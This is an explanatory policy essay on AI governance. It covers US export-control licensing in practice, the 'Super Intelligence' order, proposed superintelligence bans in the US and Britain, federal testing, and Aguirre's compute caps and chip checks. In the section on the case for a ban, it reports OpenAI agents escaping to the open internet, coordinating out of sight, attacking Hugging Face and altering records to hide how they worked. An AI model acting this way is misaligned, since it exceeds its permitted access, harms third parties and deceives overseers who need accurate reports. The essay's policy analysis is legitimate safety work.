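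### Export controls and the question of licensing

Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Customers regained access on 1 July. At the government's request, OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6. An October 2026 article on the legal site Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, describes both episodes and concludes that the United States now has a licensing system in practice.

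Export controls normally let the Commerce Department require a licence before a company supplies certain goods, software or technology to foreigners. They suit physical goods best, because a shipment has a destination. A company that offers a model over the internet has users in many countries, and it may be unable to exclude every foreigner without shutting the service down. Export controls can therefore restrict whether a company releases a model at all, including to Americans.

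This arguably amounts to licensing if developers regularly seek officials' approval before releasing a model, even though no law requires them to. After June, every leading developer knew that the government could take a new model off the market within days. A developer that wanted to avoid this had good reason to show officials its model first and wait until they were satisfied.

The government is right that Executive Order 14409 creates no licensing requirement, but the order does not reduce the Commerce Department's powers under other laws. A stronger argument against calling the current system licensing is that a real licensing system would cover every developer of a certain kind of model, whereas the government intervened in particular cases and let Anthropic's models return after 19 days. "Licensing in practice" fairly describes the government's influence over a few leading companies,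 but it applies less to a smaller developer whose model attracts no federal attention.

A formal licensing law would also protect companies in ways this arrangement does not, since it would normally set out what an applicant must show, how long officials may take and how to appeal. Here the benchmark is secret, and The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release details of its testing framework. Outsiders cannot tell whether officials held back a model because it was dangerous or for some other reason. People who want strict control of AGI should find this unsatisfactory too, because officials could also decide not to act, and outsiders would not know why.

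### "Super Intelligence" as the official name for AI

On 29 September 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*. The order directs federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence", or SI, instead of "artificial intelligence" in letters, websites, reports and policy documents. A week earlier, Trump had told the UN General Assembly that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. He then asked his followers on social media to choose between "super" and "superior" intelligence, and 65 percent of more than 50,000 votes went to "super" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*).

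Wiley explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026) that the order gives SI the existing legal definition of AI. That definition covers machine-based systems that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set, whether or not the systems exceed human ability. A spam filter fits this definition, and so did GPT-4. Existing statutes, regulations, contracts and grants keep their wording and scope.

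The new name could still cause legal trouble. Wiley warns that federal terms may no longer match those in state laws, industry standards and companies' own compliance rules. Some bills in Congress would also prohibit superintelligence in the usual sense of the word. If Congress adopted the president's use of the word for all AI, readers could think a ban on superintelligence also covered ordinary tools such as spam filters.

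Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, had 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a definition of SI for Congress to enact and to consider whether it should replace the current definition of AI. No draft seems to have become public by early December, though he may have submitted one privately. A definition as broad as the current one would only change the term, but a narrow one could give the United States its first statutory distinction between ordinary AI and something more capable.

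Agencies have begun to adopt the name anyway. The Pentagon renamed its chief AI office the "Super Intelligence Office" in November but said its mission had not changed, according to Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026).

### The accord with company heads

On the day of the renaming order, Trump published a separate accord on super intelligence, following a White House summit with technology executives. Six company heads signed it with him: Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance, in his remarks that day, praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

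Trump then announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to put the accord into practice. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and its members include Vance and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Clayton may let the industry set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards (Daws, 2026, *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*).

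American stockbrokers already have such a body. It writes rules for its members and can fine or expel them, under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which Clayton used to chair. But the law generally requires brokers to belong to it, whereas an AI company could leave a purely voluntary body whenever the rules became expensive to follow. A developer that never signed the accord would not be bound by it at all. The state laws could partly make up for this. If a signatory wrote its commitments into its published safety framework, California could fine the company for breaking them.

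### The Pentagon's committee on AGI

Congress came closest to legislating on AGI in the defence act for fiscal year 2026, which became law in December 2025. Section 1535 ordered the secretary of defense to create an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026. The committee's origins are clear from *S. 2604* (2025), an earlier Senate bill sponsored by Mike Rounds, which would have called a similar body the Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee.

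The final law dropped AGI from the committee's name, but its duties still cover AGI, according to the text in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025). The committee must prepare a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing systems more advanced than any that exist, including ones that "approach or achieve artificial general intelligence". It must also study which technologies could lead to AGI, assess whether America's adversaries are pursuing it, plan defences against their use of it, and work out how commanders could keep the ability to override an advanced system.

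The deputy defense secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead the committee, which must meet at least once every three months. Its report to Congress is due by 31 January 2027, and the deputy secretary must publish the unclassified part. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the April deadline. The committee's legal basis expires at the end of 2027.

Section 1535 defines "artificial intelligence" and "innovation ecosystem", but not AGI. The omission does little harm because nobody's rights or duties under the section depend on exactly where AGI begins. Officers who disagree about the term can study several definitions, whereas a company facing a fine would need to know which one applied. The section places no duties on companies, so it doesn't help decide whether a commercial developer has built an AGI or what should happen if it has.

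Congress has told the Pentagon to consider how humans would control a military AGI before it has one, whereas the EU Act exempts AI used exclusively for military purposes. However, the instruction only requires planning, and the committee cannot forbid the armed forces to use such a system.

### Federal moves against the state laws

The state laws may not last in their present form. On 11 December 2025, eight days before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, Trump signed an order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard". He wanted one standard instead of "50 discordant State ones", according to DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

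The president cannot repeal a state law by executive order. Either his administration must persuade a court that the Constitution or a federal statute overrides it, or Congress must pass a law that does. The Justice Department has joined a lawsuit by Musk's company xAI against a Colorado law on discrimination by algorithms. The law firm Pillsbury describes a bipartisan draft bill from June 2026 that would create a federal framework for AI and temporarily suspend certain state laws.

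There is a reasonable case for a single national law. A frontier model is the same product in every state, and filing the same incident report in 50 formats does not make it safer. California and New York have partly prepared for a national law by letting their officials accept a federal reporting standard in place of their own if it is at least roughly as strict. SB 53 also does not apply where federal law preempts it.

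Much depends on what would replace the state laws. A federal statute could require the same frameworks and reports nationwide and let the federal government stop a dangerous release, which neither state has the power to do. But if Congress suspended the state laws before agreeing on federal duties for developers, the only remaining checks would be voluntary review, an accord developers could abandon, and possible further intervention by the Commerce Department.

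## Bills to ban superintelligence in the United States and Britain

No law in force in the EU or the United States forbids a company from building an AGI. In September 2026, legislators in Washington and London put forward bills to ban superintelligence. The bills might also ban some systems that most people would call AGI, depending on how courts read them.

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, wrote the American bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The better date for its introduction is 23 September, when the sponsors unveiled it, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders introduces bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) and MeriTalk give 3 September, but the press release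 from that day, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, calls the bill "forthcoming", and Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) noted that the full text was not yet out. The gap matters because the definition of superintelligence seems to have changed in those three weeks.

### The ban, the pause and the new department

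The bill would permanently ban the development and deployment of artificial superintelligence. It would also create a Department of Artificial Intelligence and immediately pause work on "advanced AI" until the department was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that advanced AI means any system trained with 10²⁵ operations or more. As described, the pause has no fixed end date, so a president who disliked the department could prolong it by leaving posts empty.

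After the pause, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. According to Roll Call, the company would also have to submit a plan before developing a system and get final approval before releasing it to the public.

The department would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence and the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as overriding a shutdown command or carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks. OpenAI only restricted GPT-6 Astra's most powerful cyber abilities instead of removing them.

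Anyone who violated or tried to get around the ban or the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar dated 3 September, compares this with the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which normally means the government dissolves them. The bill would also commit the United States to seeking international agreements against superintelligence and to using tools such as export controls to stop other countries from building it.

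GPT-4 would have fallen under the pause, because Epoch AI estimates that its training compute was about twice the threshold. The EU uses the same threshold to decide which developers must assess systemic risks, whereas the bill would temporarily stop development of models above it. Casar stressed that the bill would not pause all AI, and companies could keep training smaller models. But every leading model of late 2026 is almost certainly above the threshold.

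### Does the ban include AGI?

According to the summary, a system counts as superintelligence if its mental abilities "match or exceed" those of people across a broad range of tasks, or if someone could easily modify it to reach that level. It also counts if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

Many people would call a system that matches human performance across a broad range of tasks an AGI. Mike Rounds's 2025 Senate bill for a Pentagon steering committee defined AGI that way, covering systems with the potential to "match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks", according to BillTrack50's summary. The White House's use of "super intelligence" for all AI would further confuse the terminology.

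The bill unveiled on 23 September appears to be narrower. According to Stan, a system must *beat* human cognitive performance in *most* domains or tasks. The Associated Press report *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) also describes a system that exceeds human ability. This part of the definition would therefore allow a machine that only equalled people. "Most" is also stricter than "a broad range", since a system could do dozens of kinds of office work without covering most of what people can do. In practice the change may exclude few systems, because software rarely has the same strengths as a person, and a system that matched people at its weakest tasks would probably beat them at many others.

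Neither version, as reported, specifies which people a system must match or beat. Morris and colleagues rated the leading language models of 2023 as equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human at most cognitive tasks. An official who applied the summary's wording to that comparison could conclude that GPT-4 was a superintelligence, which would be absurd because the model retained nothing from one conversation to the next. If the official instead compared GPT-4 with a well-educated adult, they would find that it did not earn full marks in any of the ten abilities on Hendrycks and colleagues' test.

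GPT-5 earned full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, two of the ten abilities. That is not "most" of them, but the two involve an enormous number of tasks, which a prosecutor could plausibly call a broad range. The answer depends on whether one counts abilities, tasks or occupations.

GPT-6.2 Astra is a harder case than GPT-4, because good evidence points both ways.

| Standard of comparison | GPT-4 | GPT-6.2 Astra |
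|---|---|---|
| Unskilled people, at most mental tasks | Matches them, by Morris and colleagues' rating of such models | Almost certainly exceeds them |
| Well-educated adults, on ten abilities | Falls far short, with an AGI score of 27 percent | No published score |
| Ordinary people, at unfamiliar puzzles | Falls far short | Scores 70.3 or 100 percent on ARC-AGI-3, depending on the setup |
| Epoch AI's staff, at their own work | Not tested | Falls short, at 65 percent of the expected standard |

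The phrase about easy modification would affect which puzzle score counts. Astra reached 100 percent only with software adapted to OpenAI's models, and adding such software is surely an easy modification, so a regulator applying the summary's definition would have to use the higher score. The regulator would also have to guess what other people might later add to a model, which can't be fully determined by testing the model as it stands.

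The disempowerment test fits the sponsors' fears better, since a system could be dangerous without being good at most human tasks. GPT-4 clearly does not meet it. METR put its time horizon at about five minutes, which is far too short for a task like overthrowing a government. Nobody has shown that Astra could do it either, although OpenAI put the first Astra model at its "critical" level for cybersecurity. Officials could test some of the skills involved, such as hacking and persuasion, but they would have to infer the rest, and experts could disagree about the same results.

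A third part of the bill may matter more than either test. Roll Call reports a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify their own functions. Stan describes self-modification more mildly, as a warning sign. If these characteristics are grounds for a ban, the bill could apply to many ordinary models. GPT-4, for example, could write a convincing scam email. Whether that counts as being able to "deceive humans" depends on whether the law covers only models that deceive people on their own initiative.

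### The British bill

Alex Sobel, a Labour member of Parliament, introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill on 8 September 2026. Sobel used the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbencher make a short case for a new law (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against superintelligence, drafted the bill.

The British definition of a superintelligence is a system that can seriously damage the country's security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the authorities. It does not mention human intelligence. In ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, an earlier draft, the authorities are the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* quotes essentially the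 same definition from the bill Sobel introduced.

GPT-4 would be legal under this definition, as would an AGI that did every office job well but could not defeat the state. A narrow system built to disable military networks might not be. Astra's status is less certain because "circumvent" is much easier to satisfy than "neutralise". A model that broke into well-protected networks and left the police unable to trace it has arguably circumvented them, though the prosecution would also have to prove that it could seriously damage national security.

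The draft does most of its work through what it calls precursors:

- **Resources.** The government must list computing power as a precursor resource. Suppliers that the government designates would record who uses their computing and for what purpose, as far as they know, and any supplier would have to report suspected offences.
- **Skills.** These are hacking, manipulating people into harmful acts, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology such as biological weapons. They count only if the system can use them without meaningful human direction.
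- **Accelerants.** The draft names one, which is getting AI systems to do a substantial part of AI research with real autonomy.

Developers would have to take precautions against materially improving the precursor skills, for instance by filtering their training data. Working on an accelerant would itself be a crime. The fully autonomous AI researcher that OpenAI aims to build by March 2028 would count as an accelerant, so OpenAI could not lawfully do a substantial part of that work in Britain. Google DeepMind would have even more to lose because its headquarters are in London.

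The draft punishes reckless as well as intentional development. If a developer's new model is materially better at hacking on its own than the last one, the court would presume a substantial risk that the developer was helping to create a superintelligence. The prosecution would still have to show that the developer ignored the risk, or went ahead when a reasonable person with the same expertise would not have. Neither good intentions nor following a voluntary safety code is a defence.

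Individuals could receive up to life in prison. Companies could pay £18 million or 10 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, and the court would normally order the model destroyed. Inspectors could test a model without the company watching. The home secretary could order a company to stop an activity for up to six months at a time, even if the company had broken no rule. Unlike the EU Act, which exempts military AI, the draft applies its prohibitions to the government.

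Offences under the draft bill must involve activity in Britain, so the bill also requires the government to seek a worldwide ban and to hold a ministerial meeting on the subject at least twice a year. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) describes the bill as a first step toward international rules.

Bills from individual members rarely become law without government support, which this one lacks. On 11 September more than 70 members of both houses, including 15 former ministers, asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to back the bill. The government replied that the bill was not the right approach, though Figueiredo reports that officials were exploring narrower measures on national security. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that a month later the government was struggling to agree on how far its rules should go and which risks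 they should address.

The campaign continued in the Commons on 26 October. Mansfield (2026) reports in *Ben Lake to call for restrictions on advanced AI in Commons debate* that Lake, a member of the Welsh party Plaid Cymru, planned to use a debate that evening to call for binding rules on the most powerful systems. The bill's second reading, its first full debate, was due on 13 November, but it is unclear whether members reached it that day. Burnham has since proposed an international compact on human control of AI.

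### Federal testing as an alternative

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, had proposed a less drastic bill a year earlier. According to LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, it would give the Department of Energy 90 days to set up a testing programme for the most powerful models. Developers that did not comply would pay at least $1 million a day. California's law on frontier models, which Governor Newsom signed on the day Hawley introduced his bill, caps the penalty at $1 million per violation.

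According to Congress Docket, the duty to take part would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a threshold the energy secretary could replace with another definition if Congress approved. GPT-4 used about a fifth of that compute and would be exempt. The bill also defines superintelligence in terms of long-term autonomous operation and superhuman cognitive performance, which is closer to the usual meaning than the Sanders summary was. Because the testing duty depends on compute, a developer could not avoid it by disputing whether its model was superhuman.

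Testers would assess the danger of "adverse AI incidents", including loss of control, threats to critical infrastructure and "scheming behavior". Their findings could help Congress decide whether a later ban is needed. But testing requires a system that already exists, which is a weakness of the plan for anyone who thinks that merely building a superintelligence could be fatal.

| | Sanders–Casar bill | British draft | Hawley–Blumenthal bill |
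|---|---|---|---|
| Main measure | Ban, with a pause on advanced AI | Ban, with limits on precursors | Federal testing |
| Would it have covered GPT-4? | The pause, yes; the ban, almost certainly not | The ban, no | No |
| Does it cover GPT-6.2 Astra? | The pause, almost certainly; the ban, open to dispute | The ban, open to dispute | Almost certainly |
| Heaviest penalty | 20 years in prison; dissolution of the company | Life in prison; £18 million or 10 percent of turnover | Fines of at least $1 million a day |

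### The case for a ban

Supporters argue that companies are already losing control of their systems. Sanders and Casar's main example is the attack on Hugging Face. TechSpot's *New Bernie Sanders bill would ban superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents reached the open internet and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them took part in the attack. Some experimented with altering their records to hide how they had completed their tasks. The sponsors say OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice.

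The attack is strong evidence that a leading company could not reliably contain the systems it had. By most definitions those systems were not superintelligent, so the attack also supports better containment and faster reporting, neither of which requires a ban. It justifies a ban only if methods of control will not catch up in time. Sobel believes they will not, and told Parliament that "no company, government or individual knows how to keep superintelligent AI under human control".

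If he is right, the usual approach of letting companies sell a product and correcting the rules after accidents would not work, because a superintelligence that resisted shutdown might leave nobody able to correct anything. This is also the best answer to those who prefer testing, since the accident could happen during a test.

Sanders and Casar also want to hold the companies to their own promises. Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have each said they would stop or pause development if they could no longer operate their technology safely. Each company has a commercial reason to interpret its promise loosely, because its rivals will carry on if it stops. A ban that applied to all of them would remove that reason, at least within one country.

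Some of the companies' employees have endorsed the American bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, said in a statement quoted by Cappelletti that superintelligence might turn out extremely well or extremely badly, and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking only for himself, thought an "existential catastrophe" was the most likely outcome on the present path. Their support carries some weight because they know the work and could lose their jobs if the bill passed. But they chose to endorse the bill, so we cannot tell from their endorsements how many of their colleagues agree.

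### Objections and replies

A person facing 20 years in prison should be able to know beforehand what the crime is. Researchers have had months to test Astra and still cannot agree on whether it matches human performance. A developer would have to predict whether a new model will do so before training it. American courts can strike down a criminal law that is too vague for ordinary people to understand, and the phrase "most domains or tasks" would invite such a challenge.

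Supporters can reply that the charter system would settle many cases in advance, because a company would submit its plans and the department would tell it whether to proceed. That would work reasonably well for a large company with an approved plan, but it would help less if a model turned out to be more capable than the plan predicted. The British draft addresses that problem by requiring a self-reporting scheme, so that developers who took the prescribed precautions could report an accident without fear of prosecution. However, its clause punishing developers who neglect precautions cites the wrong subsection, one that requires the minister to review an assessment.

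Another worry is that a ban would only move development abroad. Chinese companies could catch up while American ones paused, which Cappelletti calls one of the central arguments against sweeping restrictions. Casar acknowledged that some people, including in the industry, oppose a mandatory pause without an international agreement. Sanders answered with the example of Ronald Reagan, who negotiated a nuclear treaty with the Soviet Union despite his hostility to communism.

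The comparison supports the idea that rivals can make such agreements, but a ban on a level of intelligence would be harder to verify than a limit on missiles, which inspectors can count. Inspectors could also count chips, so a limit on computing would be easier to verify than such a ban. The objection also applies differently to the two countries. The leading companies are mostly American, so an American pause would slow the most advanced AI development even if China gained ground, whereas a British ban might change little beyond where people work.

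A ban would also give up whatever good a superintelligence might do, such as finding cures that people never would. Casar says he is excited about AI's potential for medical breakthroughs and that the bill leaves room for them. It does for specialised systems like AlphaFold, but a pause at 10²⁵ operations would delay new versions of nearly all the strongest general models, including those that scientists use. The harm from that delay would depend on how long the pause lasted and whether slightly older models were good enough.

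Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously but did not endorse their ban, saying that "a more measured approach is necessary". Earlier that month, he had called for an enforceable agreement between Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping. His reaction suggests that the sponsors cannot count on support for the ban from everyone who shares their fears.

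Even with such support, the bill would be unlikely to pass. Republicans controlled Congress when Sanders and Casar unveiled it, and legislators had failed to agree on much weaker rules. Trump opposed what he called a "globalist scheme to control" AI. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill has a Republican sponsor and a milder remedy, yet its last recorded action was its referral to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day Hawley introduced it. Both American bills will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, and their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them.

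## A proposal to cap computing power and make AGI developers liable

Eighteen months before legislators proposed to ban superintelligence, the physicist Anthony Aguirre published a more detailed plan. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes a worldwide limit on the computing power behind any AI model, to prevent superintelligence. Aguirre would also expose AGI developers to so much legal risk that they would not build an AGI until they could show that they controlled it. He co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, but wrote the essay in his own name. He finds the EU Act inadequate because it might keep a dangerous AGI off the European market but would not stop a company from building one.

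Aguirre separates systems governments should forbid from those they should manage. A ban has to be easy to check, so he defines the forbidden systems by the number of arithmetic operations behind them. He doubts that everyone will ever agree on whether an AGI exists, so he would deal with AGI through liability and licences, which leave courts and regulators room for judgement.

### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

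Aguirre prefers to read AGI as "autonomous general intelligence". Autonomy is the ability to act without close supervision, generality is the range of tasks a system can do and learn, and intelligence is how well it does them. A full AGI would have all three at or above the level of the best human experts, a standard Aguirre admits no single person meets. He rejects "human-level AI" as a definition because people differ so much in ability, and because machines are far better than people at some tasks and far worse at others.

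A system that lacks one of these properties is easier to control. A self-driving car acts on its own but can only drive. A highly intelligent chatbot that only answers questions does nothing until someone acts on its advice. Companies could therefore build what Aguirre calls "Tool AI" and stay outside the strictest rules. He quotes the economist Michael Webb, who thought GPT-4 and its contemporaries could support 20 or 30 years of strong economic growth even if nobody trained anything bigger.

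Aguirre acknowledges that the properties are hard to separate. Developers can turn a language model into an agent by adding software that lets it plan and take actions. He therefore counts a system as autonomous if someone could easily make it so. This closes a loophole, but a very capable chatbot may already count as AGI under his test.

### Reporting and limits on computing

Developers would first have to report how much computing power they use to a government agency. This would apply to any model that took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train or that runs at more than 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. In 2025, about 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips could run a model at that speed. Developers could start by submitting honest estimates every three months, but would later have to attach cryptographic proof to each model output.

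The legal limits would be 100 times higher.

| | Must report | Legal limit | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total computing | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP | About 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Running speed | 10¹⁸ FLOP per second | 10²⁰ FLOP per second | About 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second |

The speed for GPT-4 comes from two of Aguirre's estimates. The original model needed 560 trillion operations for each token, and it had to produce about seven tokens a second to keep up with human thought:

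560 × 10¹² × 7 ≈ 3.9 × 10¹⁵

OpenAI would therefore have had to report GPT-4 because of its training, which used about a fiftieth of the legal limit.

Aguirre would also limit running speed because newer models improve their answers by computing for longer. He estimates that OpenAI's o3 used between 10²¹ and 10²² operations on each ARC puzzle, which a competent person might solve in 10 to 100 seconds. To match that pace, o3 would have had to run at about 10²⁰ FLOP per second, the proposed limit. A system no more efficient than o3 could therefore reason at roughly human speed at most. The estimate is rough, and a more efficient model could do much more within the same limit.

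The accounting rules are stricter than those in any current law. Developers would count every computation that could have changed a given output, including data preparation, training, fine-tuning and running the model. If a company used a huge model's answers to train a small one, a method called distillation, it would have to count the training of both. However, it could stop tracing the computation back at any point where a person had made a "significant change" to the input. Aguirre does not define "significant", so a company might pay people to edit the huge model's answers and then leave that model's training out of the total.

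### Liability without fault

Someone injured by a product must often prove that the company was careless. This is difficult with AI, because even the developers may not know why a model did what it did. Aguirre proposes that the law treat building or running a highly autonomous, general and intelligent system as "abnormally dangerous", much as it treats transporting explosives. Liability would then be strict, so the developer would have to pay for any harm even if it had taken every precaution. It would also be joint and several, so a victim could claim the full amount from any of the companies responsible, and the companies would then split the cost among themselves.

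Executives and board members would be personally liable for gross negligence or wilful misconduct, with criminal penalties in the worst cases. A judge could order a company to stop training or running a model that endangered the public.

Developers could return to ordinary liability by showing in a safety case that their system was weak, narrow, passive or reliably controllable. A safety case is a structured argument backed by evidence, and a government agency or an accredited auditor would have to approve it. Developers who used little computing could also qualify, with only credible estimates of how much they used. Aguirre would set that threshold at no more than a tenth of the legal limits, which for training means at most 10²⁶ FLOP. GPT-4 would probably have qualified as both weak and passive, since he rates it below expert level and does not consider it autonomous.

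### Five tiers of oversight

Aguirre expects regulation to take over from liability once governments have had time to write it. He sorts systems into five tiers, from RT-0 to RT-4.

| Tier | Systems covered | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | Strong in none of the three properties | No duty | No duty |
| RT-1 | Strong in one | No duty | Depends on risk and use; may need an approved safety case |
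| RT-2 | Strong in two | Register with the government | Approved safety case and independent audits |
| RT-3 | Strong in all three | Get a safety and security plan approved | Safety case that guarantees a limit on the risk of major harm, plus a shutdown switch that nobody can remove |
| RT-4 | Above either limit on computing | Forbidden | Forbidden |

Aguirre cites GPT-4 as an example of strong generality but not of strong autonomy or intelligence, which puts it in RT-1. OpenAI would not have needed permission to train GPT-4, but the separate computing rules would have required it to register the training run.

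GPT-6.2 Astra is harder to place. It is clearly general and probably autonomous, since OpenAI's "critical" cybersecurity rating for the first Astra model implies that it can work without step-by-step guidance. To count as strong in intelligence, a general model must match human experts "across a broad range of tasks". Astra's mathematics scores support the view that it does, but its results on Epoch AI's own work do not. If regulators decided that it matched experts, Astra would be in RT-3, and OpenAI would have needed approval before training it. As under the American ban bill, a developer would have to guess how regulators would classify its next model.

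The tiers also cover some harmless systems. Aguirre lists MuZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned to play chess, Go and video games, as strong in both generality and intelligence. That puts it in RT-2, so DeepMind would have to register it and commission independent audits before releasing it. Exempting models that use little computing power from these requirements would solve this, but Aguirre would exempt them only from strict liability.

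### Checks built into chips

A modern phone runs only approved operating software because its hardware checks the software's cryptographic signature. Aguirre would use similar features in AI chips, each of which would hold a secret key for signing messages. This would allow several kinds of check:

- An inspector could send a chip a message and time the signed reply. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds is at most 300 kilometres away.
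- The manufacturer could restrict which other chips a chip can connect to, which would limit the size of a cluster.
- A chip could stop after a set amount of computing unless a regulator renewed its licence.
- A chip could produce a signed record of the code, data and computing used in a training run.

Inspectors would learn how much computing took place without seeing the model or its data. Aguirre thinks this is practical because so few companies make AI chips. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that etch the most advanced chips, and TSMC of Taiwan manufactures the vast majority of those used for AI.

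The United States would start by asking companies to halt any new training run that might exceed 10²⁷ FLOP. Within about a year, it would require registration and controls on chips. It would then negotiate a treaty with China and the other countries that make advanced chips. The treaty would create an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear programmes. Chips would report directly to this agency, which could lower the limit as algorithms improved. Countries that stayed outside the treaty would lose access to the best hardware.

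### Why computing is an imperfect measure of ability

A limit on computing restrains ability only as long as the ability takes a lot of computing to produce. Aguirre cites a study which found that the computing needed for a given performance in image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If general models followed the same trend, a capability that takes C₀ operations today would take

C(t) = C₀ / 2.5ᵗ

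after t years. Since 2.5⁵ is about 98, a model that needs 10²⁷ FLOP today would need only about 10²⁵ five years later. The treaty agency could keep lowering the limit, but it would then have to police ever smaller groups of chips. Aguirre concedes that on this trend a limit on computing "would not be a useful one for very long".

The computer scientist Sara Hooker, quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), goes further and calls fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". One problem is that fine-tuning a model typically takes less than 1 percent as much computing as its initial training, so a developer can change what the model does while adding little to the total.

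*Beyond Training* (2026) lists four ways, taken from work by Pistillo and Villalobos, to produce a leading model while staying below a training threshold. A developer can fine-tune a smaller model, reuse parts of existing ones, enlarge a trained model instead of starting again, or let a model compute for much longer when it answers. Existing thresholds don't address the last method because they all base duties on the computing used in training, not on the computing a model uses when it runs. Aguirre's plan does better because it counts the training behind any reused model and limits how fast the finished system can run.

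Even his accounting would be hard to apply to large teams of AI agents. He would count the agents' computing together if they influence one another's output. But a developer can count only the agents it knows are cooperating, and OpenAI was reportedly slow to notice the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Restricting the connections between chips would not have helped much, because agents can exchange text over an ordinary internet connection.

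Large training runs need enormous numbers of chips, so governments can see who is attempting one and roughly predict how capable the model will be. Caputo explains that regulators would lose these advantages if bigger runs stopped being the main source of progress. In early 2025 he saw signs that ever-bigger runs were reaching their limits, partly because developers were running short of text to train on. If so, chips would become easier to obtain and many more companies could catch up with the leaders. He recognises that this might not happen, since running models for longer also takes a lot of hardware.

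Caputo suggests that regulators require more openness from developers, hire more experts, and look for scarce inputs other than computing power. For example, a model trained on specialised biological data could face extra tests even if it used little computing power. He also warns that a government able to monitor AI closely could abuse that power, and that rules built around scarce inputs may protect large companies from competition.

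These weaknesses are a bigger problem for Aguirre's limit of 10²⁷ FLOP than for his reporting threshold of 10²⁵. A reporting threshold that covers too many models mostly adds paperwork, but the limit does nothing to stop a dangerous model trained with less computing power.

### Can liability prevent a catastrophe?

Damages cannot compensate people killed in the disaster, and a company cannot pay more than it owns. Once the possible harm exceeds a company's whole value, ten times more harm does not increase the penalty the company faces.

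Aguirre answers that liability works before any harm occurs, because executives who could lose their own money or go to prison would have a strong reason to hold back. He hopes companies would not develop full AGI until they could make it safe. This is plausible for executives who know their system is dangerous, but less plausible for those who sincerely believe it is safe or who expect a rival to build the same thing if they stop.

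He doesn't rely on liability alone, and he says it "is not the right mechanism" for preventing large-scale risks to the public. But a legislature could change the liability rules quickly, because it wouldn't first have to agree on detailed technical standards. The court orders would also take effect before any harm occurred, but only if someone outside the company knew enough to ask for one.

### Dependence on rival states

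A treaty to cap computing power needs at least the United States and China. Aguirre thinks each must first decide for itself against superintelligence, since major powers have seldom let others stop them from developing a technology they strongly wanted. Chip controls could then reassure each side that the other was keeping its word. But the controls could not bring about that first decision, and a country that made its own advanced chips could leave them out.

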